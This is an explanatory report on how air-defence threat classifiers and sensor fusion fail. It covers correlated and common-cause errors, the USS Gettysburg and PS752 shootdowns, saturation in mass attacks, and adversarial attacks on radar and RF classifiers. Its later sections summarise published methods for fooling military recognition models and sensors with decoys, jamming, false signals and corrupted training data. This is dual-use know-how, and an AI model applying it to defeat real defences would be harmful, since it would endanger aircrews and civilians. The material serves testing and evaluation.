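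A correlation of 0.1 matters here, though it would be negligible in many other settings, because *a*² is so small that the added term exceeds it once *r* is greater than about *a*. With *a* = 0.01, a correlation of only 0.01 doubles the rate of joint errors, and keeping that rate below 1 in 4,600 requires a correlation no higher than about 0.012. Improving the sensors doesn't remove the problem. If each had a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, a correlation of 0.1 would make joint errors about 100 times as frequent as they would be if the sensors were independent, compared with 11 times for the original pair.

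A common-cause failure is one fault or condition that makes several sensors or checks wrong together. Suppose that each sensor gives a false alarm on 1 in 100 harmless objects, and that one in ten of those false alarms has a cause that fools every sensor, while the rest are independent. Two sensors would then be wrong together on about 1 harmless object in 925, and three on about 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million if all false alarms were independent. The third sensor adds almost nothing because the common cause alone affects 1 object in 1,000, so money would do far more good spent on removing that cause than on a fourth sensor.

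### What agreement costs in misses

A designer can require both sensors to indicate a threat before the system fires. This reduces false alarms, but a threat escapes if either sensor misses it. If each sensor has a miss rate of *m*, the pair misses a fraction 2*m* − [*m*² + *r* · *m*(1 − *m*)] of threats, where *r* is now the correlation between their misses. If one alarm is enough to fire, the system misses fewer threats but has more false alarms. The table uses the same invented sensors, which each miss 5 per cent of threats.

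| Rule for firing | False alarms, *r* = 0 | False alarms, *r* = 0.5 | Misses, *r* = 0 | Misses, *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 1 per cent | 1 per cent | 5 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Both must agree | 0.01 per cent | 0.5 per cent | 9.75 per cent | 7.4 per cent |
| Either is enough | 2 per cent | 1.5 per cent | 0.25 per cent | 2.6 per cent |

If the sensors' errors are independent, requiring both sensors to agree cuts false alarms to a hundredth of the single-sensor rate and nearly doubles misses. A commander who thinks a false engagement is much worse than a miss may well accept that. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the same rule only halves false alarms and still raises misses by almost half.

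A majority vote among three sensors can reduce both false alarms and missed threats. If all three sensors are independent, the vote misclassifies 0.03 per cent of harmless objects and misses 0.7 per cent of threats. Correlation between the sensors reduces these gains too. Pairwise correlations do not fully determine how often all three sensors fail together, so testers have to count those failures directly.

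The rule also has to cover a missing sensor. Suppose cloud blocks the camera and the software falls back on radar alone. The false alarm rate then rises from 0.01 to 1 per cent, although nobody has changed a threshold. If the software holds fire instead, the threats get through.

### Where shared errors come from

Sensors that look separate often depend on the same track. If the radar track determines where the camera points, the camera will never capture an object that the radar missed. If the radar merges two aircraft into one track, the camera may photograph one of them and the software may attach the result to both.

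Networks can make one measurement look like several. A ship may send a track over the data link, and another unit may send it back under a new track number. If the software treats the returning track as new evidence, it counts the same likelihood ratio twice, and a ratio of 95 becomes 9,025. According to Central Command, Patriot units reinforced one another in much the same way before they shot down the F/A-18 in 2003.

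The software needs a common clock and a common direction for north to match two sensors' measurements. A half-second clock error displaces a jet flying at 250 metres a second by 125 metres, which can create a second track or attach an IFF reply to the wrong aircraft. An alignment error rotates the bearing of every object the sensor detects.

Weather can correlate errors even when the sensors don't influence each other. Suppose storms cover 10 per cent of tracks, and each sensor raises a false alarm on 8.2 per cent of harmless objects in a storm but only 0.2 per cent otherwise. Each sensor's average rate is still 1 per cent, and within each kind of weather the errors are independent. Overall, both sensors raise a false alarm on about 1 harmless object in 1,500, nearly seven times the 1 in 10,000 expected from multiplying their average rates, and almost all of these shared errors occur in storms.

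Learned models for different sensors can share a gap in their training data, as the networks in an ensemble can. Programmed rules can also share a gap when engineers write them from the same intelligence estimate. A human reviewer who sees the same display inherits its errors. An opponent may try to deceive several sensors at once, but ordinary faults alone can make a system fail if its design assumes the sensors are independent.

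A missing IFF reply is weaker evidence that an aircraft is hostile if the interrogator may have failed. The interrogator is the equipment on the ground or ship that sends the query and receives the reply. Suppose that 2 per cent of friendly aircraft fail to reply when it works, and that no hostile aircraft ever replies. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.02 = 50 in favour of hostile over friendly. When the interrogator has failed, it receives no replies, so every friendly aircraft in the area looks suspicious at once. The ratio is then 1, and silence is no evidence either way. If the interrogator has an undetected fault 10 per cent of the time, the overall ratio is about 8.5.

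Software can handle this by ignoring a missing reply when it detects that the interrogator is faulty. But if the software treats every object as hostile unless IFF confirms that it is friendly, a faulty interrogator can lead the system to fire on friendly objects.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

An investigation the US Navy released in December 2025 describes such a case. The cruiser USS Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the ships around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. It used Aegis, the Navy's computer system for tracking objects and controlling weapons. Aegis follows programmed rules, and the ship's captain decided to fire, so the case gives no evidence about learned classifiers.

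On 21 December 2024 the Truman's aircraft attacked Houthi forces in Yemen, who responded with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the Gettysburg's crew had expected. *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*, citing a US official who spoke to The War Zone, reports that the ships shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones. Shortly before midnight GMT, the Gettysburg mistook returning F/A-18F fighters for anti-ship cruise missiles. It fired two missiles within about a minute, according to Marine Corps Times. One destroyed a jet, but both crew members ejected and survived. The other passed one or two plane lengths behind a second jet. The ship also targeted a third aircraft but did not fire at it.

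Several means of identifying the jets had failed or were working badly. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigation on the ship's IFF, which intermittently displayed out-of-date returns, did not display Mode 5 replies, and failed to match replies with tracks from the network that ships use to share radar data. Link 16 had dropped out repeatedly in the preceding days and hours. Marine Corps Times reported that one outage lasted from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m., so it ended more than two hours before the shots.

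Radar coverage was also poor. Because a helicopter was landing on the Gettysburg, the crew had to reduce the coverage of the ship's main radar until shortly before the engagements. The E-2D Hawkeye, a radar aircraft that watches the sky around the ships, also had radar trouble that night.

*U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (The Aviationist, 2025) reports that the watch in the ship's combat information centre changed while the fighters were on their way back. The new operators did not know that IFF had malfunctioned (The Washington Times, 2025), and they saw the jets as "unknown". To someone who believed IFF was working, the missing identification looked like evidence that the aircraft were hostile. Some of the crew also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, which made any unknown object seem more likely to be hostile before anyone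 looked at the sensors.

These failures had more than one origin. The helicopter landing and the Hawkeye's radar fault had no obvious connection, so they may have coincided by chance. But the IFF and Link 16 problems had persisted for weeks. When one check is already broken, a single new fault can leave the crew with two broken checks, and one new fault is far more likely than two on the same night.

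Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, has proposed a single cause for several of the failures. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, written before the Navy published its findings on the shootdown, he said that IFF replies, the positions that friendly aircraft send over Link 16, and electronic-warfare reports had repeatedly become stuck in one Aegis subsystem. In his account, one operator identified the jet from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report it, but the report never got through. Another operator had received a positive IFF reply earlier, yet after the helicopter landed and the radar detected the jet again, somebody labelled it an incoming missile.

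If Eyer is right, three apparently separate checks depended on the same software. Suppose four checks each fail to recognise a friendly jet one time in ten. All four would fail on 1 jet in 10,000 if they were independent, but on 1 in 100 if three of them shared a subsystem and always failed together, with only the fourth independent.

Eyer relied on unnamed people who knew about parts of the incident, and nobody has publicly confirmed his explanation in full. The Navy's findings partly support it. The investigators listed problems with both IFF and Link 16 position messages, and a Navy official acknowledged faults in Aegis software. He told reporters that the IFF problem affected other ships "across the board", so a second opinion from a neighbouring ship might have been subject to the same fault. According to The War Zone, the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies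 since the incident.

The investigators still held the captain responsible. They found his decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him, and Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes their verdict that it was "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also found that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shots. An officer monitoring the battle for the group gave no order to stop for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. The captain, Justin Hodges, left the ship in January 2025. The press reported that the Navy relieved him, but Eyer says it did not fire him.

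The public summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) mentions poor joint training, a lack of cohesion and the crew's failure to challenge one another forcefully, but not IFF or Link 16. The Aviationist states that no mechanical failures contributed, although the same article describes the IFF and radar malfunctions. The investigators' statements quoted in the press support a combined explanation, in which equipment problems removed evidence that the jets were friendly, and the crew did not know how much was missing or use what remained. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the group.

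### Flight PS752, January 2020

On 8 January 2020 an air defence unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had recently fired missiles at US positions in Iraq and expected an attack in return. A person launched the missiles that hit the aircraft, and the official reports concern equipment, procedures and human decisions rather than a learned classifier.

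Iranian investigators traced the misidentification to an alignment error. According to Janes, the missile unit had moved and its crew failed to realign the system with north. Iran's *Factual Report*, released in July 2020, put the error at 107 degrees, and the final report of March 2021 put it at 105. The operator saw a target to the west-southwest, at a bearing of 250 degrees, flying north-east on a course of 52 degrees. Subtracting 107 degrees from both the bearing and the course puts the target to the south-east, where the airport was, flying north-west. The figures are consistent with a departing airliner, but they all come from Iran.

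An error of this kind affects every check that uses the same bearings. A second look with the same radar would have shown the airliner in the same wrong place, and a longer track would only have made the false course look more certain. The error also placed the airliner in the direction of Iraq, from which the operator might have expected an attack. Only a source with its own reference for north, or a person who knew where the airliner was, could have exposed the error.

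An independent source is useful only if its data reach the person deciding whether to fire. FlightGlobal reported that Iran's civil authorities had sent the flight plan to the military and that a civil-military coordination centre was receiving civil radar data. The Canadian government's investigators wrote in *Command and Control Failures*, a chapter of their report, that Iran had not shown whether any of this information reached the missile unit.

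Iranian procedure required the operator to get approval before firing. The unit tried to report the target to a coordination centre, but the operator then fired without confirmation, breaching procedure, according to AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020). Iran suggests that a communications outage contributed. The *Factual Report* says the misalignment began a "hazard chain" that other planned measures could have controlled. The final report, quoted in AeroInside's *UIA B738 at Tehran on Jan 8th 2020, lost height after departure*, attributed the failure of those measures to an unanticipated error in identifying threats.

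Canada, which lost 55 citizens and 30 permanent residents, rejected much of this account. Its investigators used both classified and public information for Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021). They judged that the operator had probably failed to align the system, or to correct the misalignment during the six hours the unit was operating, but concluded that this "on its own should not have resulted in the shoot-down". They found no information to contradict Iran's claim that the operator fired without approval. Their main objection was that Iran focused on one operator and ignored failures by senior officials, including the decision to leave the airspace open.

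*Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752* also concludes that the unit's commanders very likely missed numerous chances to find the error and remove the operator from duty. Four airliners had taken off immediately before PS752, and the same misalignment would probably have made them appear to come from the wrong direction too. If the operator had followed the stated procedure, he would have asked his commanders to identify them. The report also questions the communications outage, because a general disruption should have affected other missile units and Iran had not reported that it did.

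Both governments thus treat the misalignment as part of the explanation but disagree about how much it excuses. Canada's argument is more convincing on this point, because an alignment error of over 100 degrees should be easy to find near a busy airport, where every departing airliner is a target with a known position. If several known aircraft all appear rotated by the same angle, the sensor is the likely cause.

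### Counting joint errors

To find out whether two sensors are independent, testers need to observe the same objects with both at the same time. Testing them separately might establish that each has a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, but not how often both are wrong together. The testers also need a record of each object's true identity that comes from neither sensor. If they rely on IFF to label aircraft as friendly, they will never find an IFF error.

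The basic tool is a joint error table. This invented one covers 10,000 harmless aircraft:

| | Camera wrong | Camera right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Radar wrong** | 11 | 89 | 100 |
| **Radar right** | 89 | 9,811 | 9,900 |
| **Total** | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Each sensor is wrong about 1 per cent of the aircraft, so independent sensors should be wrong together about once. They were wrong together 11 times, which implies a correlation of about 0.1. Because 11 is a small number, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.19.

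Testers need a separate table for threats, since the sensors may share few false alarms but many misses. Combining both classes in one table would also mislead them, because good sensors agree whenever both are right, even if their errors are independent. Tables for different weather, ranges and types of aircraft can show where the joint errors come from. In the earlier storm example, separate tables would show independent errors in each kind of weather, so the testers would know to set a different limit for storms.

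Showing that correlation is low requires many tracks. With false alarm rates of 1 per cent, a correlation of 0.01 means about 2 joint errors per 10,000 harmless aircraft, compared with 1 under independence. A test of 15,000 independent tracks without a joint error would rule out the higher rate with 95 per cent confidence. But independent sensors would average 1.5 joint errors in that test and fail it 78 per cent of the time. To give them about a nine-in-ten chance of passing, testers would have to allow some joint errors and use roughly 130,000 tracks.

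### Introducing faults on purpose

A joint error table made on quiet days gives testers little information about faults that did not occur on those days. They can get some of the missing information through fault injection, in which they introduce a known fault and record what else goes wrong. They can do this with recorded data, in a simulator, or on real equipment with the weapons disabled. They might switch off the IFF interrogator, shift a clock, rotate a sensor's reference for north, interrupt the data link, or return a unit's own track to it as if another unit had sent it.

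For each fault, testers should measure how far the fused score moves and whether the error rates change. They should also record whether the software detects the fault, stops using the affected evidence and warns the crew. After the Gettysburg incident, an obvious test is to introduce an IFF fault before a change of watch and then ask the incoming operators which systems they can rely on.

The results can be combined with maintenance records to estimate how often joint errors will occur in service. If *c* stands for each possible condition of the equipment, including normal operation, then

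P(both wrong) = Σ P(*c*) × P(both wrong | *c*).

Suppose a fault is present 2 per cent of the time, and during it both checks misidentify the same 20 per cent of friendly aircraft. The fault alone adds 0.4 percentage points to the joint error rate, which is 40 times the total rate of 1 in 10,000 that two independent sensors would produce. Halving the time the fault goes unrepaired would halve its contribution without any change to the classifier.

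Fault injection covers only the faults that testers think of, and there are soon too many combinations to test them all. Twenty faults make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Testers can start with pairs of faults in components that share a computer, a power supply or a network connection, and with faults that crews already tolerate for weeks. They can also limit how many known faults a system may have and still fire without review, so that its safety does not depend on an untested combination.

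## How error rates change in a mass attack

Even with every sensor working, an interception system can make more errors when many objects arrive at once. The software may assign a radar return to the wrong object, the radar has less time for each object, and the software and crew have less time for each decision. These problems tend to raise both false alarms and misses. But a mass attack also raises the share of objects that are real threats, so an alarm is more likely to be right even if the classifier has become worse.

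A mass attack saturates a defense when it involves more objects at once than the sensors, software, interceptors or operators can handle at normal quality. Errors can start to rise well before saturation.

### Matching radar returns to tracks

A radar return gives an object's position but does not identify the object. The software has to match returns to tracks, a step known as track association. For each track, it predicts the object's current position and searches a region around that point, large enough to allow for measurement errors and turns. If the region contains one return, the software adds it to the track. If it contains several, the software usually picks the set of matches that best fits all the predictions together.

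Let λ be the expected number of stray returns, from other objects or clutter, in the search region. If strays are scattered at random, the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−λ). This is 9.5 per cent at λ = 0.1 and 63 per cent at λ = 1. Ten times as many objects in the same airspace are enough to cause that increase. Objects that fly in groups are closer together than the formula assumes, so the probability is higher for them.

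The search region also grows when the radar looks less often, because the object has had more time to move. If halving the number of looks doubles the uncertainty in each of three dimensions, the region becomes eight times as large. Even with the same number of objects in the sky, λ then rises from 0.1 to 0.8, and the probability of a stray rises from 9.5 to 55 per cent.

A stray return sometimes causes a wrong match, which can make the track's speed badly wrong. Suppose the radar scans once a second and the software picks a return 500 metres too far ahead. A jet flying at 250 metres a second then appears to fly at 750. A programmed rule or a learned model could classify the jet as a missile, even if it classifies accurate tracks perfectly.

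The software can keep several possible matches open until later scans show which was right. This takes a lot of computing power, because ten tracks and ten returns can be paired in 3,628,800 ways. Practical software drops the unlikely combinations early, and it has to drop more of them as the number of objects in the sky grows.

### How a friendly aircraft gets a hostile label

Suppose a cruise missile has track number 17, labelled hostile, and a returning fighter has track number 22, labelled friendly after an IFF reply. Their paths cross, and for a moment both radar returns fall inside the search regions of both tracks. If the software assigns each return to the wrong track, track 17 then follows the fighter and track 22 follows the missile. The labels stay with the track numbers, so the display now labels the fighter hostile and the missile friendly.

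One swap causes both a false alarm and a miss. Changing the firing threshold won't prevent this, because each score was correct for the object that produced it.

New evidence can correct the labels, but it takes time. If the odds that track 17 is hostile are 1,000 to 1 and each look at the fighter halves them, the software needs ten looks to bring them down to about even. That takes ten seconds at one look a second, but 40 seconds at one look every four seconds, and the battery may have fired by then.

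Designers can reduce the risk by making the software treat both labels as doubtful after a close crossing and send a new IFF query. That protects the fighter only if its transponder works.

### Less radar time for each object

Suppose a radar can make 200 looks a second. With 20 objects, each gets ten looks a second, but with 200, each gets only one. If the measurement errors are independent, the average of ten looks is about 3.2 times (the square root of ten) as precise as a single look.

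Fewer looks at each object can greatly increase classification errors. For example, a classifier might compare one measured feature with a threshold halfway between the average threat and the average non-threat. If these averages are four standard deviations apart after ten looks, both error rates are 2.3 per cent. With one look, the averages are about 1.3 standard deviations apart, and both error rates rise to about 26 per cent. The rise would be smaller if successive looks tended to repeat the same error, because the lost looks would have added less information.

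A radar can look more often at the objects that seem most dangerous. This helps the classifier classify those objects but leaves the radar less time to observe the others and to search the sky. It may then start tracking a new threat late or not at all.

Learned models can also produce scores that are too high in a mass attack if developers trained them on long, clean tracks of single objects. The tracks in an attack are short and noisy, which is a distribution shift from that training data.

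### The review queue

An operator who needs 20 seconds to review a track can review three a minute. If twelve tracks need a decision within the same minute, nine go unreviewed. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the battery would hold fire on all nine, and any threats among them would get through. In automatic mode, it would fire at any of the nine that the software had labelled hostile.

The choice of which three tracks to review therefore matters a great deal. If two of the twelve are friendly aircraft and the reviewer picks at random, there is a 55 per cent chance of reviewing neither and less than a 5 per cent chance of reviewing both. Starting with the tracks whose labels are most doubtful would be better, provided that the software can identify them. Doubling the reviewer's speed would still leave six tracks unreviewed, and covering all twelve would take four people, each reviewing a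 different three at the same time.

Queues also form when the reviewer can keep up on average. If tracks arrive at random and each review takes exactly 20 seconds, standard queueing theory gives the average wait before a review begins:

wait = 20 seconds × *u* / [2(1 − *u*)],

where *u* is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. At 50 per cent the wait is 10 seconds, at 80 per cent it is 40 seconds, and at 95 per cent it is more than three minutes. A crew that copes well on an ordinary day may therefore have very little spare capacity. If tracks arrive faster than three a minute, the queue grows for as long as the attack lasts.

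Grigoraș and Mușat describe the same problem in drone defence. Operators have to follow the attackers, watch their own side's aircraft and choose weapons at the same time, and the weapon tasks draw attention away from identification. They would let software select the weapon and carry out the engagement, while people make the final decision on identity. This would free some of the operator's time and shorten the queue, but a person would still have to decide what each track is. Whether a review is worth its delay also depends on how many errors the reviewer catches.

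### Time budgets in the Naval Postgraduate School study

Jones and colleagues estimated how much time a crew or its software would have for each decision. They divided the work, from detection to assessing the shot, into 17 decision steps and calculated the available time from published ranges and speeds. For example, a ship's Aegis radar with a range of 310 kilometres would detect a hypersonic missile only about a minute and a half before impact.

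Automation was rated from 1 (a person does everything) to 10 (the software acts alone), and each simulation was run 1,000 times.

| Threat | Time available | Who decides | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone detected at very long range | 58.65 minutes | A person, with 3.45 minutes per step | 1,000 |
| DF-21D missile | 9.72 minutes | A person and software, divided by risk | 0 |
| DF-21D missile | 9.72 minutes | The same, with six steps more automated | 1,000 |
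| DF-17 hypersonic missile | 1.51 minutes | Software, with 0.09 minutes (about 5 seconds) per step | 835 |

The team first set each step's level of automation by the harm an error could do. Two steps rated as high risk, checking how close friendly forces were and selecting an attack option, stayed largely with a person. With these settings, the DF-21D missile arrived before the attack selection was complete in every run. To succeed in time, the team had to automate both steps further, along with four others, which gave software a larger part in the check that protects friendly forces.

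The success rates are weak evidence. Jones and colleagues had no measured decision times, so they divided the drone's flight time by 17 to get a person's time per step, and did the same with the DF-17's flight time to get the software's. The 835 successes therefore do not show that any existing software could finish a step in five seconds. The simulation also assumed no missed detections or failed intercepts.

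It also covered only one threat at a time, and the team recommended that later studies simulate several. A crew that has plenty of time to deal with one drone may have almost none for each drone in a large group. By a rough extension of the team's method, if 39 of the drones appeared together and a crew dealt with them one after another, it would have about a minute and a half for each, the same as for a single hypersonic missile.

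### More alarms are real, but each friendly aircraft is in more danger

In this invented comparison, the classifier performs much worse during an attack than on a quiet day, but a far larger share of its alarms are correct.

| | Quiet day | Mass attack |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 1 | 50 |
| Harmless aircraft | 1,000 | 50 |
| False alarm rate | 0.2 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Miss rate | 2 per cent | 10 per cent |
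| Expected false alarms | 2 | 2.5 |
| Expected misses | 0.02 | 5 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 33 per cent | 95 per cent |

If a false engagement is as bad as a miss, the firing rule favours acting on every alarm during the attack but not on the quiet day. A commander could correctly conclude that the software should have more freedom when the attack begins, but a harmless aircraft is also 25 times as likely to set off an alarm then as on the quiet day. A test report that gives only the share of alarms that are real would not show this increased danger to the pilot.

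The harm done by a false engagement may also change. If the battery is likely to run out of interceptors, wasting one on a harmless object can let another threat through. *F* then rises, and the battery should require stronger evidence before it fires.

A single base rate for the whole sky can also mislead. Most objects approaching from the enemy's direction may be threats, while nearly all those on a return route to a friendly airfield are still friendly. The base rate can fall again within minutes after a wave of attackers passes. Software that corrects its scores for the base rate would need to track these changes, because an outdated rate would make it too likely to fire on friendly aircraft returning after the attack.

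### Two events in Kuwait in March 2026

A miss and a false engagement happened in Kuwait within about 21 hours of each other, early in the war between Iran and the United States and Israel. Neither is known to have involved an AI classifier. The official findings on both are brief, and much of the detail comes from anonymous sources.

Air defenses missed the Iranian drone that killed six US soldiers at Port Shuaiba on 1 March. US Army investigators found that neither radar nor any other defensive measure detected it and that no alarm sounded before it struck. They also described the most intense sustained air attack on US forces since the Second World War, in which defenders intercepted most of the hundreds of ballistic missiles and thousands of drones. These findings appear in *Army investigation indicates air defenses failed in deadly Kuwait attack*, an ABC News story carried by the radio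 station KJLH.

The timeline gives little support to saturation as the cause, although the size of the attack makes it an obvious possibility. Soldiers had sheltered in bunkers since 7 a.m., and a loudspeaker announced an all-clear at about 9.38. The drone struck about 20 minutes later, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), which describes the heavily redacted Army report. Whoever gave the all-clear presumably believed the attack had paused. An overloaded radar could still have missed the drone, but these accounts of the investigation do not mention one.

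"None of the sensors picked it up," an anonymous source told the Washington Post, as quoted in Anews' *Iranian drone that killed 6 US troops in Kuwait evaded air defenses* (2026). A US official identified the drone as a jet-powered Shahed, according to The Times of Israel's *US Army probe finds Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait*. Military briefers reportedly told the soldiers' families that the drone used new technology and was "undetectable" at the time.

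A simpler explanation is that the port lacked suitable equipment. Its only US air defence was a Patriot system poorly suited to drones, according to Associated Press reporting relayed by Inquisitr. According to the Army report, however, all US bases in Kuwait had layered defences against missiles and drones. If the port lacked suitable equipment, existing types of sensor might have been enough, whereas an undetectable drone would have required a new kind.

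The false engagement took place at about 7 a.m. local time on 2 March. CENTCOM stated that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three US F-15E fighters during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones, and that the cause was under investigation. Seven months later, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, still attributed the losses to friendly fire without naming a shooter or a cause.

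*Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (Antena 3, 2026) relays a more specific account that unnamed sources gave the Wall Street Journal. According to these sources, one Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot mistook the three jets for enemy aircraft and fired three missiles, all of which hit. Kuwaiti forces were on high alert because of a drone attack, and the F-15Es were declared hostile when they appeared on radar. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that experts who examined images of the incident also concluded that an F/A-18's missile had hit at least one jet, and adds that the public information does not fully explain the misidentification.

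In the opinion article *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense*, Laird blames air defence operators who were following "a cluttered radar picture". If that is right, the incident is a clear example of errors under load. But CENTCOM's statement does not mention clutter, and Laird's account is hard to reconcile with the account that a lone fighter pilot was responsible. Both accounts could be partly true if operators on the ground labelled the jets hostile and the pilot acted on that label. The public evidence does not show who made the first mistake.

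Nobody can calculate a false engagement rate from these events, because that would require the number of friendly flights that Kuwaiti forces observed. The Congressional Research Service lists four F-15Es destroyed in the war by early October, three of them by friendly fire. If one pilot misidentified a single formation, those three losses are closer to one error than to three independent ones.

### Reporting errors at each level of load

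A load test measures how a system's errors change as the number of simultaneous tracks rises. Testers should report the results separately for each load level, as in this invented example.

| Simultaneous tracks | Threats never tracked | Tracks with another object's label | False alarm rate | Miss rate, tracked threats | Labels that arrive too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 per cent | 0.1 per cent | 0.2 per cent | 2 per cent | 0 |
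| 50 | 1 per cent | 0.5 per cent | 0.5 per cent | 3 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 200 | 6 per cent | 6 per cent | 7 per cent | 12 per cent | 30 per cent |

A single average would hide the high false alarm rate in the bottom row. If 9,900 of the harmless tracks came from the lightest load and only 100 from the heaviest, the overall false alarm rate would be 0.27 per cent, compared with about 7 per cent at 200 tracks. The column for late labels matters because a correct label is useless once the last chance to intercept has passed. If the system relies on human review, the report should also give the share of tracks that a person reviewed in time.

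Load depends on more than the number of tracks. Twenty objects that keep crossing one another can be harder to follow than 100 spread across the sky, so testers should also report λ, the expected number of stray returns in a search region. They should keep the share of threats fixed while raising the number of tracks, then vary that share separately. Including the same difficult case, such as a friendly fighter with a dead transponder, at every load level shows how load alone affects the error rate for that case.

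Testers can also use a simulator to find out why the errors increase. They can rerun the same attack with every return assigned to the correct track, then with unlimited radar time, and then with unlimited time for decisions. If correct assignment removes most of the false alarms, the developers should work on the tracking software, because retraining the classifier would achieve little. The improvements from the separate reruns may not add up to the total increase in errors, because the causes can interact. For example, fewer radar looks at a target enlarge the region that must be searched for its next return.

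Testers need enough independent trials at each level. To show a false alarm rate below 1 in 460 at three levels, they need about 1,400 harmless tracks without an error at each, or about 4,200 in all. Objects in the same simulated attack, like tracks from the same test day, are not fully independent, so testers learn more from many different attacks than from one very large one.

Tests should also include attacks larger than planners expect. Some systems may get gradually worse as the load rises, while others may work normally up to a limit and then drop tracks or show positions that are several seconds old. The test report should state the load at which this begins and whether the software warns the crew. Real operators need to take part in some runs, because a simulated reviewer that always takes 20 seconds will not get tired, hurry or look at the wrong screen.

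## How error rates change when an opponent tries to deceive the system

A load test shows how the system performs when many objects are in the air at once, but the testers choose the attacks. An opponent looks for the attacks that the system handles worst and repeats them. Even a careful measurement of the error rate in ordinary conditions therefore puts no upper limit on the error rate in war.

### Average and worst-case error

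Let P(*c*) be the share of test cases in condition *c*, such as a particular combination of weather, route and type of object, and let *m*(*c*) be the miss rate in that condition. A test measures the average:

average miss rate = Σ P(*c*) × *m*(*c*)

An opponent who can choose the condition will pick the one with the highest miss rate:

worst-case miss rate = max *m*(*c*)

Suppose there are 100 equally common conditions, and a classifier detects every threat in 99 of them but misses every threat in the last. Its average miss rate is 1 per cent. If an opponent finds the last condition and produces it in every attack, the miss rate rises to 100 per cent. If the opponent produces it in only one attack in ten, and otherwise attacks in random conditions, the miss rate is still about 11 per cent.

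Adding random trials is a poor way to find such a weakness. By the earlier calculation, 60,000 trials without an error show that the error rate is below 1 in 20,000. If the weak condition arises naturally in 1 case in 100,000, a test of that size has a 55 per cent chance of not including it. The limit on the average error rate would still be correct, but it would not apply to an opponent who can create the condition in every attack.

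Programmed rules also have worst cases, and an opponent may learn a rule's limits from captured equipment or long observation. With learned models, there is the added difficulty that a very small change to an input can sometimes change the label completely, so a model may fail under conditions an engineer would not have thought to list. An input deliberately altered to make a model err is called an adversarial example.

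Researchers measure resistance to such changes as robust accuracy. If *f* is the classifier, *x* an input and *y* its true class, then

robust accuracy = P(*f*(*x*′) = *y* for every *x*′ within distance ε of *x*),

where ε limits how much the attacker may change the input. Nobody can try every *x*′, so researchers search for one that causes an error and count the inputs for which the search fails. A better search might find more errors, so the measured figure is usually an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

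### Which deceptions cause which errors

| Interference | What the opponent does | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Decoys | Sends cheap objects that resemble threats | False alarms |
| Jamming | Drowns a sensor or radio link in noise | Misses |
| False signals | Imitates a genuine return or message | False alarms |
| Altered appearance | Changes how a real threat looks to a sensor | Misses |
| Corrupted training data | Gets misleading examples into the training set | Unjustified confidence |

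Decoys, jamming and false signals can each cause more than one kind of error. Decoys cause misses indirectly when they use up interceptors or reviewers' time. Jamming can cause false alarms if it blocks the IFF replies that protect friendly aircraft. False signals can hide a real object or create a fake one. *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks* (2026), which concerns short-range imaging radar, tests attacks that suppress the true target and attacks that replace it with a fake. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026), one kind of interference with radar images led to missed objects, numerous false detections and lower confidence in the objects the software still found.

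Corrupted training data affects only learned models and is the hardest of the five methods to notice in a test. If the test recordings come from the same source as the training recordings, they may contain the same misleading examples, and the classifier will pass. Testers can reduce this risk by using test recordings from a separate source and checking the labels themselves.

### Experiments with radar, radio and infrared

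Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, tested networks that recognise ground vehicles in images from synthetic aperture radar, which maps the ground from a moving platform. Their main network classified 99.6 per cent of unaltered images correctly. The researchers then added a few simulated objects to each scene. When the objects' positions and orientations were random, 7.4 per cent of the previously correct answers became wrong. When an optimisation program chose the positions and orientations, the figure rose to 69.1 per cent, which left accuracy at roughly 31 per cent.

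That attacker knew the model but not the radar's viewing direction. When the attacker also knew the exact direction, the fooling rate reached 99.2 per cent. Keeping the model secret gave only partial protection. An attack prepared against the main network fooled a different one 76.9 per cent of the time, although attacks prepared against other networks transferred less well. These results come from a simulation that left out radar shadows and some reflections between objects, and Lemeire and colleagues state that nobody has yet published a complete physical demonstration in flight. The experiment is stronger evidence about the gap between random and deliberate interference than about what would happen to a fielded radar.

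*Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (2025) found the same gap in software that recognises drones by their radio transmissions, not by radar. In a digital test where the attacker knew the model, the attack reduced measured detection performance for one type of drone to near zero, while random noise had a negligible effect. The software still detected other drone types normally, so a crew watching its overall performance might have noticed little. The interfering signal also worked at various ranges when the researchers sent it over the air.

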